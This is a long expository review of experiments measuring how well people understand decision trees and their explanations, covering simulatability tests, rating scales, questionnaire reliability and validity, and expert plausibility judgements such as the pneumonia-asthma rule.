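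With all weights set to 1, the correlation with the ratings was 0.74 for c₁ and 0.90 for c₂. Weighting each leaf by its share of the cases raised c₂'s correlation to 0.94. (With the same weights, c₁ for the lender's tree is 2.2, the average number of conditions per applicant that CREP would later measure.) The number of leaves correlated more strongly with the ratings than any of these. Piltaver and colleagues see the weights as the main advantage of their measures, because a lender can use them to specify, for example, that short paths matter most for rejected applicants. This is reasonable, but the ratings do not test it, since nobody told the respondents which leaves were important.

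Eleven trees are also very few for estimating a correlation. The 95 percent confidence interval for depth's correlation of 0.57 runs from about −0.05 to 0.87, so depth could matter a great deal or not at all. The intervals for the correlations of 0.97 and 0.94 run from 0.89 to 0.99 and from 0.78 to 0.98, so the data can hardly show whether the leaf count or the weighted c₂ is better. On average, respondents rated none of the 11 trees as "difficult to comprehend", and Piltaver and colleagues warn against applying the results to large trees. The respondents all worked or studied in computing, so loan officers might find even these trees hard.

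The "compare" task suggests that how a tree is drawn matters as much as the tree itself. On a scale from −3 to 3, respondents preferred a coloured diagram to a plain-text version of the same tree by an average of 2.31. They preferred a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10 by 1.92, and meaningful feature names to meaningless ones by 1.54. Respondents had used the coloured style throughout the survey, which will have raised its score. Even so, a researcher who compares two models drawn in different styles could easily measure the effect of the styles instead of the models.

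### Trees against arithmetic

This problem affects the largest of these experiments. For *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Friedler, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2019) recruited 1,000 people online and gave each a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, in random order. A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total is high enough. The neural network did similar sums in three intermediate nodes and then combined the results.

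For each model, participants first worked out the output for a given set of numbers, which tested simulatability. Then they answered a "what if" question, which asked for the new output after one of the numbers changed slightly. The features had names like "a" and "b" and came from artificial data, so participants couldn't rely on background knowledge as they could with the animals. The analysis covers the 930 people who got a simple addition right and confirmed that they had answered as well as they could.

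| Model | First question correct | "What if" correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |
| Guessing | 465 (50%) | 465 (50%) | about 233 (25%) |

The last row gives the chance level, the score that guessing would produce. Friedler and colleagues chose the numbers so that the correct answer to each question was "yes" half the time and the change reversed the output half the time. A participant who guessed would be right on half of the first questions and half of the second, and would get both right in a quarter of the pairs. Guessing the first answer and repeating it for the second question would do no better.

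The neural network's 54 percent on the "what if" question is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The tree's 77 percent is well above chance, but luck can account for part of that score. Suppose that some participants worked out the answer and everyone else guessed. To reach 77 percent in total, about 55 percent must have worked it out, because half of the remaining 45 percent would be right by luck. The same calculation for the "what if" question gives about 25 percent for logistic regression and 7 percent for the neural network. These estimates are rough, because someone can follow nine questions correctly and slip on the tenth.

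Even 77 percent is far below the 97.6 percent in the animal survey. The participants were members of the public, and they had none of the practice questions that Piltaver and colleagues required. The trees were also harder, since the researchers set no limit on their depth, and one example path had ten questions. Much of this difficulty came from the data, because in three of the four data sets the correct output depended on which side of a slanted boundary a point lay. Logistic regression can express a slanted boundary with a single weighted sum, but a tree tests one number at a time, so it has to approximate the boundary with many small steps, like a staircase. Trees therefore did best even though most of the data sets suited logistic regression.

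Friedler and colleagues also proposed predicting these results without participants, by counting the operations a program performs when it runs the model on one case. Each question on a tree's path adds three operations (looking up a value, checking whether the program has reached a leaf, and choosing a branch), and the leaf adds two. A path with d questions therefore takes 3d + 2 operations. In their examples, a path with five questions takes 17 operations and a path with ten takes 32.

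For trees, the operation count is the length of the path in different units, and it gave similar results to question depth. As the count rose, participants took longer and made clearly more mistakes. Piltaver and colleagues, who used shorter paths and trained respondents, could not establish the effect on mistakes. Long paths seem to be harder to follow, even on a task this mechanical.

The number of operations has much less support as a measure across types of model. Accuracy showed no clear trend with operations for logistic regression or neural networks. The counts for these two types did not overlap, so the experiment could not separate the effect of the number of operations from the effect of the type of model. Like computing time, the measure treats a multiplication as no harder than a comparison.

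The models were also presented differently. Participants saw the tree as an ordinary diagram, but they saw the other two models as worksheets with boxes for each multiplication and sum, and the network's worksheet ran over several pages. Friedler and colleagues acknowledge that their results are about the models and the representations together. The worksheets were also needlessly long. In the last step, participants had to turn the total into a number between 0 and 1, using a formula they could enter into a search engine, and answer "yes" if the result was at least 0.5. That happens exactly when the total is zero or more, so they could have skipped the formula and checked the sign. A better worksheet might have closed some of the gap between 425 and 594. Many people would still make mistakes multiplying decimals, so trees probably have a real advantage, but nobody can tell its size from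 this experiment.

Evidence from a more realistic setting also suggests that layout matters. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (2026), 22 clinicians diagnosed lung disease with the help of a conversational AI that explained itself in different formats. Decision trees caused the lowest mental load and flowcharts the highest, although the two formats are similar. An explanation that is easy to follow does not necessarily lead to better diagnoses, however. The experiment detected no effect of format on diagnostic accuracy, although with only 22 participants it could easily have missed one.

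### What slows a reader down

Since simple counts can mislead, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, studied which kinds of complexity slow people down when they use decision sets, which are collections of independent if-then rules. The rules described the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, again so that participants couldn't rely on background knowledge. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked a recommendation against the rules, or said whether changing one fact about the alien would make a difference. The researchers told them to put accuracy first and speed second, and most of the effects then appeared in response times.

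Adding new concepts slowed people the most, by as much as about 20 seconds per answer. A concept here is a named combination of conditions that the reader has to look up. Making the rules longer added around 10 seconds. Repeating terms across several rules added a few seconds at most, which was not statistically significant. The researchers were surprised that people were also slower when a concept was named and defined separately than when its conditions were written out in full inside the rule.

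This matters for one way of shrinking a tree, which is to define a term that combines several questions. The lender could define an "established customer" as someone with a high income and a home. The tree would then need only two questions, whether there are missed payments and, if so, whether the applicant is an established customer. It would make the same decisions with three leaves instead of five. The tree would score better on any measure that counts leaves, but a reader who has to look up "established customer" may well be slower than before. Trees differ from decision sets, and a loan officer would learn the term within a day, so this needs testing on trees and with people who use them regularly.

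The "what would change" questions were the hardest. People took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer on them than on predictions and got more of them wrong. In the experiment by Friedler and colleagues, participants did equally well on both questions about the tree, but the question about a change only required them to follow the tree again with a new number. Lage and colleagues asked whether the change would make a difference, so participants had to work out two results and compare them.

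All three tasks ranked the kinds of complexity in the same order, so Lage and colleagues suggest that researchers could save money by using only the simplest task. This may work for choosing between two designs, but it could miss differences between groups of people. In the animal survey, the gap between experts and students was small in the simplest task and large in the harder ones.

Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people and analysed 367, mostly because the others failed the practice questions. The exclusions removed a lot of noise, but the results describe people who can pick up formal rules quickly. This limits how well they apply to settings such as lending, where a bank cannot exclude rejected applicants who find its explanation confusing.

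### Quizzes when people see only one path

Participants in the experiments described so far saw the whole model, but a rejected applicant usually gets a single path. *Explaining Tree Model Decisions in Natural Language for Network Intrusion Detection* (Ziems, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations of single paths. The tree, with a maximum depth of four, classified network traffic as harmless or as a threat. To make quiz questions from each path, a program worked out the range of values that would keep a case on the path, picked a value inside or outside that range, and generated a question about whether the outcome would have been the same.

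Their example uses a tree that identifies species of iris. A flower has petals 0.9 cm wide, and its path through the tree covers widths between 0.8 and 1.75 cm. The program might prompt the reader to judge whether the outcome would have been the same with a width of 0.5 cm. The reader can answer "true", "false" or "unsure", and the correct answer is "false".

Ten people with a background in machine learning or security took the quiz. They scored an average of 12.4 out of 25 after reading explanations from a template, which had one sentence for each question on the path, and 17.3 after reading explanations by GPT-4, a large language model. Ziems and colleagues conclude that the language model's explanations gave people a much better understanding. However, random true-or-false answers would average 12.5, so people did no better on average with the template explanations than they would have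 by guessing.

This has more to do with the information in each explanation than with its style. A path shows what keeps a case on it, but not where the case would go if it left. The applicant at leaf D, for example, cannot tell from her path that the lender would also have accepted her with a low income. GPT-4 received a description of the whole tree, so its explanations could include information from outside the path. The quiz may therefore have measured how much information each explanation contained, as well as how clearly it was written. The researchers could have separated the two by adding the neighbouring leaves to the template.

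Experiments can also test how well people learn from a tree. Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, used trees to train people to recognise cases of suspected cancer that need further tests. More rules contain more knowledge but also overload the learner, so the researchers looked for the best selection of rules. They found that people's comprehension was related to characteristics of the tree, and trained a machine-learning model to predict it. They then used the model to choose trees for Crohn's disease, and new participants understood and classified significantly better. The formal scores for trees mostly still haven't had their predictions tested on new material like this.

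### Following a tree without knowing why

The Ms. Pac-Man experiment in *ReShap* shows that a person can follow a tree without knowing what its features mean. The tree's questions are about 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen, and nobody can say what any of them means. In one example, feature 13 is 6.81, which is above 0.81, so the reader goes right. Feature 7 is 0.00, below 1.97, so the reader goes left. Feature 11 is 11.71, below 20.08, so the reader goes left again and arrives at "action 7".

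Anyone who can compare decimals can answer this correctly without having seen the game. Participants answered such questions about only one tree and no other model, so the experiment cannot show that trees are easier than other models. It is also somewhat unclear which tree people saw, because the printed questions give values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12, which do not match well with thresholds such as 0.81 and 20.08. The researchers list the features' lack of meaning as a limitation and hope to add meaningful ones later.

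Most of the questions in the other experiments have the same weakness to some degree. People would score just as well on the lender's tree if the predictions at leaves A and B were swapped, so their scores would not reveal the error. High scores do show that people can follow a tree to its prediction. That is worth knowing because an applicant who can do this can check the lender's decision, and the experiments with logistic regression and neural networks suggest that many people cannot do the same for other models.

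Some tasks require more than following the tree's branches to an answer. To find the flightless birds, people had to compare leaves and see what the tree had separated, and correctness dropped to 72.8 percent. To say which features are irrelevant to a change of class, they had to know which questions would no longer come up. Even these tasks test only whether people understand what the tree does, not why it does it. The reasons lie in the records from which the learning program built the tree. The lender's tree treats a missed payment as a bad sign because past borrowers who missed payments more often failed to repay, but the diagram doesn't show this.

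A scored experiment needs questions with known answers, which is probably one reason researchers have asked so little about why a leaf makes its prediction. Some questions about this can still be scored. Suppose leaf B showed that 30 of its 50 past borrowers had defaulted, and the tree predicts the majority outcome. A researcher could ask what the leaf would predict if ten of those 30 had repaid. The answer is "accept", since only 20 of the 50 would then have defaulted, and a person can only work this out by knowing where the prediction came from.

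A language model can also supply reasons, as GPT-4 did when it added background knowledge about network attacks to the paths. These reasons may be true of attacks in general even if they played no part in how the learning program chose the tree's questions. The quiz questions were only about where the outcome would change, so they could not have revealed a false reason.

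## Surveys that ask people how well they understand

Researchers can ask people how well they understood a tree instead of scoring their answers to questions about it. This is quicker, because nobody has to write questions with known answers. It also works for questions that have no correct answer, such as whether an explanation felt too long. But people may be wrong about how well they understood the tree.

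Researchers collect these opinions in three main ways. With a Likert scale, people respond to a statement like "I understood why the lender rejected this applicant" by choosing from ordered answers, such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In a paired comparison, they see two models and say which is easier to understand, and sometimes by how much. In a ranking, they put several models in order. Researchers cannot tell from rankings or comparisons whether people found every model confusing, since the best of three confusing models still comes first. The number of paired comparisons also grows quickly, because n models make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so three models need three comparisons and ten need 45.

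### What an average rating takes for granted

Researchers usually number the answers on a Likert scale from 1 to 5 and report the average. This assumes that the answers are equally far apart, although we only know their order. Suppose two loan officers both answer "agree" for one tree, while for another tree one answers "strongly agree" and the other "neutral". Both trees average 4. But if the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" is twice as large as the others, "strongly agree" should count as 6, and the second tree averages 4.5 while the first stays at 4.

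People also have to interpret the answer options in the same way. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, interviewed people who had tried out a draft questionnaire with a seven-point scale. Some said they felt neutral but had chosen 5, although the midpoint was 4. The researchers then labelled each point with wordings that earlier research had found to be roughly equally spaced.

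An average can also hide disagreement. A tree's average rating is 3 both when everyone is neutral and when half the respondents strongly agree and half strongly disagree, so a researcher has to report the spread. Even a perfectly spaced scale doesn't measure understanding if the statement is about something else. Someone may agree that "the explanation was clear" because the sentences were short, without having followed the logic.

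### Turning comparisons into a ranking

Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked students to compare decision trees and rule-based models in pairs. They used the analytic hierarchy process to turn the answers into a ranking. Thomas Saaty developed this method in the 1970s to help people make complex decisions, according to EBSCO's *Analytic hierarchy process (AHP)*.

Each comparison needs a number, usually on a scale from 1 for equal to 9 for an extreme difference, with 3 for moderate, 5 for strong and 7 for very strong. The pymcdm software manual *Subjective weights* uses this scale. Suppose a student compares the lender's tree, a list of rules and a much larger tree. She gives the lender's tree a 2 against the rules and a 4 against the large tree, and gives the rules a 3 against the large tree. The reverse comparisons get the reciprocals, so the large tree scores 1/4 against the lender's tree.

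| | Lender's tree | Rules | Large tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's tree | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Rules | 1/2 | 1 | 3 |
| Large tree | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 |
| *Column total* | 1.75 | 3.33 | 8 |

The researcher divides every number by its column total and averages each row. The lender's tree gets 0.571, 0.600 and 0.500, which average 0.557. The rules average 0.320 and the large tree averages 0.123.

The student's answers are slightly inconsistent. If the lender's tree is twice as understandable as the rules, and the rules are three times as understandable as the large tree, then the lender's tree should be six times as understandable as the large tree, but she said four. Averaging reduces the effect of small conflicts like this one, but it can also hide serious ones. If a student moderately prefers the lender's tree to the rules, the rules to the large tree, and the large tree to the lender's tree, her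 preferences are circular. All three models then score exactly 1/3, the same as if she had found them equally understandable, so a researcher has to check the answers for contradictions before trusting the scores.

The geometric mean is the right way to average several students' answers. If one student answers 4 and another answers 1/4, their opinions cancel out, but the ordinary average is 2.125, which favours the first model. The geometric mean is the square root of 4 × 1/4, which is 1, so it favours neither model.

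Allahyari and Lavesson found that the students perceived decision trees as more understandable than rule-based models. On at least one of the two data sets, they also found more complex models less understandable, which fits the poor ratings that Piltaver and colleagues recorded for trees with many leaves. But the scores measure only how understandable the models are relative to each other. They always add up to 1, so the lender's tree could score 0.557 whether the student understood it perfectly or hardly at all.

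### Ratings from people who have used the explanation

Mutahar and Miller (2022), in *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree*, collected ratings and test scores from the same people. They used a neural network that identifies birds in photographs and a method that finds "concepts" the network responds to (recognisable parts of an image, such as a head). The original method explained the network with a linear model, which gives each concept a weight and adds up the results. They replaced the linear model with a decision tree whose questions are about the concepts, illustrated with sample images.

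Thirty-five people saw the tree explanations and another 35 saw the linear ones. After three practice images, each participant saw six new images and predicted which of four classes the network would choose. The tree group was right 74.7 percent of the time and the linear group 62.8 percent, a statistically significant difference. Random guessing would have been right 25 percent of the time. The tree group was also more confident in its predictions, at 3.9 out of 5 compared with 3.3. Both groups took about the same amount of time.

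Participants then rated five statements, adapted from Hoffman and colleagues' Explanation Satisfaction Scale, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

| What the statement was about | Linear | Tree | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the AI system classifies inputs | 4.2 | 4.5 | no |
| Being satisfied with the explanation | 4.2 | 4.5 | yes |
| Whether it is detailed enough | 4.0 | 4.4 | yes |
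| Whether it is complete | 3.8 | 4.2 | no |
| Trusting the AI system because of it | 4.1 | 4.4 | no |

The tree scored 0.3 or 0.4 points higher on every statement. These gaps are too similar to show that the tree improved satisfaction but not understanding. With 35 people in each group, small differences in the pattern of answers determine which results reach significance.

Ratings and performance therefore agreed about which explanation was better, as they had when Huysmans and colleagues tested decision tables. But the ratings poorly reflected how well people had done. The linear group rated its understanding 4.2 out of 5 after getting more than a third of the predictions wrong.

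The procedure may also partly explain the agreement. Mutahar and Miller showed participants the network's actual answer after each test image, so when they rated the explanation, they knew how often it had led them to the right answer. A rejected applicant who reads a path through a decision tree does not get this feedback.

The participants also could not tell how well the explanation matched the network. They found the tree more satisfying than the linear model, but across a range of settings it agreed with the network on an average of 78.7 percent of images, compared with 88.9 percent for the linear model. Both did best with four classes or fewer, as in the experiment.

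### Similar ratings, four times the errors

In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023) tested explanations of decision trees that predict coronary heart disease. They expected that people without medical or technical training would understand the model better if they saw the whole tree rather than just one patient's path. Participants' ratings did not match their performance.

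Both kinds of explanation were in written English. The local explanation gave the path for one patient. The global explanation listed all the rules in the tree that lead to a high risk and stated which one applied to the patient. Each kind had an easy version, from a tree with six leaves, and a hard version, from a tree with nine or ten. The baseline was SHAP, a method that scores how much each feature contributed to a prediction. The researchers applied it to the easy local tree and showed the features with positive scores as a bulleted list.

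Forty-nine people recruited online judged all five explanations. For each one, they first read the patient's details and ticked the features they thought would influence the prediction. Then they saw the prediction with its explanation, ticked the important features again, and rated how strongly they agreed with several statements. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree).

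They calculated each participant's error as

error = d(V, C) / N

where V is the set of features the participant ticked after reading the explanation, C is the correct set, and N is the number of features on the list. The function d is the Hamming distance, which counts the features on which V and C differ. Suppose a lender's list has ten features, and the correct ones are income, home ownership and missed payments. An applicant who ticks income, missed payments and age has left out one correct feature and added one wrong one, so the error is 2/10, or 0.2.

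| Explanation | Rated understandability | Rated completeness | Rated as too long | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP list | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Local, easy | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Local, hard | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Global, easy | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Global, hard | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.30 |

Rated understandability rose slightly, from 0.71 for the easy local explanation to 0.74 for the hard global one, while the error more than quadrupled, from 0.07 to 0.30. The rise in the rating is about an eighth of a step on the five-point scale. No difference in rated understandability or completeness was statistically significant, but errors were significantly higher for global explanations than for local ones, and for hard versions than for easy ones. People did notice that the global explanations were longer than necessary.

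The flat ratings are even more surprising given the wording of the understandability statement, "Based on the explanation I understand how the model would behave for another patient." A list of every high-risk rule contains that information, but a single path gives almost no information about patients who leave it. People who had read only a path should have disagreed with the statement far more often, and they did not.

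The errors are harder to compare than they look in the table. For a local explanation, the correct features were those on the patient's path, but for a global explanation they were all the features in the tree. A participant who found the right rule for the patient in a global explanation and ticked only the features in that rule would have made an error for every other feature in the tree. Longer explanations also had more correct features to miss. With 11 features on the list, a participant who ticked nothing would have an error of 0.27 if three features were correct and 0.55 if six were.

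The scoring also counted some sensible answers as mistakes. The researchers illustrate their method with the example of Mr Bender, whose risk is high because his weight is unhealthy and he drinks more than a certain amount of alcohol, "even if" he is not a heavy smoker and his cholesterol is not high. In this tree, heavy smoking and high cholesterol each lead to a high risk too, so Mr Bender's risk would be high whatever he smoked and whatever his cholesterol. His weight and drinking are therefore a minimal sufficient reason. A reader who ticked only those two features would have understood what the prediction depended on, but the formula would count two errors because the path also contains the other two. The hard explanations used this "even if" wording, and about half the participants or more left out the features that followed it. Sivaprasad and colleagues attribute this to the phrase's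 ambiguity. Other errors were more clearly mistakes, such as choosing the wrong one of several cholesterol measurements.

For these reasons, the figures do not show that people understood the global explanations four times worse. The two local versions make a fairer comparison, since both count only the features on a path. Between them, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.13 and the rating fell from 0.71 to 0.67, which is the expected direction but too small a change to be significant. The ratings were at best a weak sign of how well people understood the explanations.

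Every participant saw the SHAP baseline first, while still learning the task, which could have raised their errors and lowered their ratings. They had some practice by the time they saw the easy local explanation, which came from the same tree. Sivaprasad and colleagues acknowledge that this order may have biased the comparison. They could have avoided the problem by varying the order between participants. In any case, the two explanations did not differ significantly in errors or rated understandability.

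Some participants also had strong preferences that the averages don't show. The researchers used a program to sort the participants into three groups, each made up of people with similar ratings and scores. Eleven people strongly preferred local explanations, 16 strongly preferred global ones, and the other 22 leaned mildly towards global. All three groups made more errors with global explanations, including the people who liked them best. This is more informative than the difference in the groups' ratings, which is expected because the program sorted people partly by those ratings. Four in five participants were between 18 and 30, while the patients in the trees were all 60 or older, so few participants had a personal reason to study the explanation closely.

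Interpretability ratings can also fail to match how useful a text is for training a model. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) found in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* that 100 participants gave their lowest interpretability ratings to the long reasoning texts of the language model DeepSeek R1, although training smaller models on those texts produced the most accurate answers in all but one case.

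### Testing the questionnaire

Many researchers write a rating statement for a single experiment and never test it. Schuff and colleagues point out that such a statement may work well, but without a test there is no evidence that it does. They developed a questionnaire for *perceived system predictability*, the degree to which people feel able to predict how a system will behave. This is the subjective counterpart of simulatability.

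The researchers started with 60 statements. Six experts rated how relevant and clear each one was, and members of the public then explained in their own words what the statements meant. The researchers removed or reworded the ones that caused confusion, tested the remaining 12 on 200 people, and kept six, including "I can tell which responses the system will likely give."

A questionnaire is *reliable* if it measures consistently. One common check is whether people who agree strongly with one statement also agree strongly with the others. Cronbach's alpha summarises this in a single number. In its simplest form, for k statements with an average correlation of r between them, it is

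α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The six statements had an average correlation of 0.804, so α = 4.824/5.02 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. Two statements with the same correlation would give only 0.89, because extra statements average out the quirks of each one. Calculating alpha requires at least two statements, because it depends on the correlation between them.

A questionnaire is *valid* if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and a high alpha does not show that it does. Answers to six statements about how attractive a diagram looks could be just as consistent. To test validity, Schuff and colleagues made five versions of an imaginary system that sorts coloured shapes into two classes. Some versions showed participants fewer examples, and some gave inconsistent answers. The ratings followed these differences, and differences between versions accounted for about a quarter of the variation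 in scores. The questionnaire distinguished six of the ten pairs of versions, and the differences it missed were mostly subtle.

A second experiment, with another 200 people, was less encouraging. The system judged whether restaurant reviews were positive or negative by adding up scores for their words. Participants studied 20 examples, predicted the system's answers for new sentences, and then filled in the questionnaire. The correlation between their ratings and their share of correct predictions was 0.05. With 200 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.09 to 0.19, so any simple relationship is weak. However, a more flexible analysis that also took account of trust, time and other factors found that people with higher predictability ratings made somewhat more correct predictions, while people with higher trust made fewer.

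Ratings and performance also responded to different changes. Highlighting the important words in colour led to higher ratings than showing the same information as a bar chart, with no detectable effect on correct predictions. Adding random noise to the system made people's predictions worse, but did not detectably lower their ratings. (Only 25 people saw each noisy version, so a small drop could have gone unnoticed.)

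Schuff and colleagues suggest that the participants relied on their own sense of whether a review was positive, and mistook this for knowledge of the system. They had no such opinion about the coloured shapes. If this is right, ratings of trees about loans or heart disease are less trustworthy, because nearly everyone has some idea of what ought to matter there. It would also help explain why people sometimes give high ratings to explanations that contain no information.

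### Understanding the words in a path

Even a short path is useless to readers who do not know what its features mean. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an applicant who can make sense of "your income was too low", but probably not of "your character was too low". The paper's questionnaire measures how well people understand single features, with eight statements for numerical features and nine for categorical ones. The researchers tested it on 1,440 people, who each rated three of nine features, which included debt, credit score and total cholesterol.

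The survey's reliability is good, but its validity is less certain. Rossberg and colleagues found two groups of statements that people tend to answer alike. The first is about understanding and includes statements such as "I know what this feature measures." The second has three statements, on whether the feature should be used to predict the outcome, whether it is important, and whether its influence is fair. People can understand a feature perfectly and still object to it on all three counts. Earlier in the project, the researchers had rejected a suggestion to ask about fairness and bias because they considered it unrelated to understanding.

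The mixture matters because the final score is the average of the ratings for all eight statements. Suppose a lender's tree uses the applicant's age. Everyone knows what age is, so it gets a 5 on the five statements about understanding, but people think using it is unfair and give it a 1 on the three about importance and fairness. Its score is 28/8, or 3.5. A vaguely understood "stability index" that gets a 3 for understanding and a 5 for importance and fairness scores 30/8, or 3.75, so it is ranked as more understandable than age. Reporting the two groups of statements separately would solve this.

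The same problem may have affected the first use of the questionnaire, in *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026). People rated the features in two data sets, one for predicting which customers would leave a phone company and one for predicting who smokes. The features that scored as least understandable were whether a customer has a partner and how well a person hears in the left ear. The researchers were surprised and suspected that people did not know how hearing was measured. But people may have understood both features and seen no reason to use them, since few would expect hearing to help predict who smokes.

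The researchers then selected the ten most predictive features in each data set, kept the five with the best understandability scores, and trained decision trees on them. These trees were less accurate than trees trained on the five most predictive features, by 1.5 percentage points for the phone company and 0.5 for smoking. That loss is small enough to accept if the explanations are easier to understand. But the scores came from only 54 people, with about 14 ratings per feature, and the raters disagreed widely. Rossberg and colleagues have also not yet tested the explanations on readers. One of the original smoking explanations mentions a triglyceride level of 89, so a researcher could ask people who say they understand that feature whether 89 is high or low.

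## Judgements of whether an explanation is reasonable

An applicant can understand every word of a path through a decision tree and still think it is no reason to refuse a loan. Researchers collect such opinions by asking people whether an explanation makes sense, which of two explanations is more convincing, or how willing they would be to act on one. The answers measure plausibility. Judges who know the subject can also find conflicts between the model and existing knowledge. But people can only judge the explanation they read, which may not describe what the model did.

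### What a reader can and cannot catch

Suppose a survey shows people one of two explanations for why a lender rejected an applicant. The first gives a low income and a missed payment as the reasons. The second gives a low income and no missed payments, which is what the lender's tree would produce if someone swapped the predictions at leaves A and B. Either explanation can be faithful or unfaithful.

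| Explanation | What happened | Result of the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable and faithful: "low income, missed payment" | The lender's tree rejected the applicant at leaf B | People accept it, correctly |
| Unreasonable and faithful: "low income, no missed payments" | The swapped tree rejected the applicant at leaf A | People object, and the lender finds a real error |
| Reasonable and unfaithful: "low income, missed payment" | A neural network rejected the applicant because of a postcode, and a surrogate tree supplied the reasons | People accept it, and the postcode goes unnoticed |
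| Unreasonable and unfaithful: "low income, no missed payments" | A neural network rejected the applicant because of large debts, and a surrogate tree supplied the reasons | People object, but the error is in the surrogate |

The first and third explanations have the same wording, as do the second and fourth, so even the best credit expert could not tell the explanations in either pair apart by reading them. A reasonableness survey can therefore reveal bad policies only when the explanation describes them accurately, and someone has to check faithfulness by other means. This makes the surveys more useful for a tree that makes the decisions than for a surrogate.

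Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons, for which someone acted, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. A faithful explanation gives something like a motivating reason, and people in a reasonableness survey judge whether it is also a normative one. A missed payment may be a good reason to reject the applicant in the third row, but the lender's next applicant from the same postcode may never have missed one.

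### Why doctors objected to an accurate rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the mid-1990s project that produced the best-known faithful but unreasonable rule. The researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, scoring 0.86 for ranking patients by risk on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

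Another program in the project learned readable rules from the same data, and one of these rules was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The researchers asked the doctors about this rule. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors thought it over and said it was probably a true pattern in the data, even though they considered asthma a serious risk factor. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Caruana (2017) adds that these patients also tend to seek help sooner.

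The rule was accurate about patients who had received this care, but the hospitals wanted to use the model to decide who should receive it. A model that counted asthma as a sign of low risk could have led them to send patients with asthma home. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the danger, because those patients had received the same care. The doctors could see the danger because they knew how hospitals treat asthma, which was not in the data.

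The researchers could not read the neural networks, but reasoned that the networks must have learned the same asthma pattern from the same patients. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the networks without the asthma patients. But they could not tell what else the networks might have learned, such as a lower risk for pregnant women, who also receive aggressive treatment. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing a single weight.

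Caruana and colleagues later used 14,199 patients from one of the original data sets to train a newer kind of readable model, which graphs the effect of each feature. Asthma again seemed to lower the risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same cause. An expert can delete or redraw such a graph, but the data are little help in deciding how high to draw the new line because they contain few asthma patients who went without intensive care.

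Whether the rule is reasonable depends on how people use it. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the original model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care they normally get. A survey that asks doctors whether a rule "makes sense" without naming its purpose could therefore get opposite answers from doctors who agree on all the facts.

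A lender could end up with the swapped tree in a similar way. Suppose its staff closely supervised every low-income borrower who had missed a payment, and these borrowers then repaid more often than the rest. A learning program trained on these records would produce a tree that treats a missed payment as a good sign. A loan officer who remembered the supervision could explain the mistake.

### Effects in the expected direction

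Many objections concern the direction of an effect, as with asthma. Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, found similar problems in rules for detecting early dementia from patients' ages, education and answers to memory tests. One rule classified patients as normal if they had more than five years of education, did not know the date and could not name a nearby street.

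The researchers gave the learning program a list of expected directions. For example, more mistakes on a memory test could only count as a sign of impairment. The program then ignored any condition that went the other way. Without the list, the average set of rules had 4.65 conditions, of which 2.13 went in the wrong direction. With the list, the average was 4.30 conditions, none of which went in the wrong direction. Accuracy hardly changed, at 90.6 percent without the list and 90.7 percent with it.

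Two neurologists then rated, from 0 to 10, how willing they would be to follow each of 32 sets of rules in screening patients. Half of the sets had been learned with the list.

| | Rules learned without expected directions | Rules learned with expected directions |
|---|---|---|
| Neurologist 1 | 3.25 | 5.56 |
| Neurologist 2 | 0.25 | 2.38 |

The first neurologist had worked on the project for a year and knew that its aim was to produce comprehensible rules. The second had no connection with the project, so the second neurologist's ratings are better evidence. They rose by 2.13 points, almost as much as the first neurologist's 2.31, but only to 2.38 out of 10. The second neurologist clearly objected to more than the wrong directions.

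The number of wrong directions correlated with the ratings more strongly than the number of conditions did (0.43 against 0.21 for the first neurologist, and 0.62 against 0.02 for the second). However, the experiment was a weak test of length because the program had already shortened all the rules. Pazzani and colleagues later added a second medical problem in *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001). On average, experts were again more willing to use the rules with expected directions, and these rules were at least as accurate as the others.

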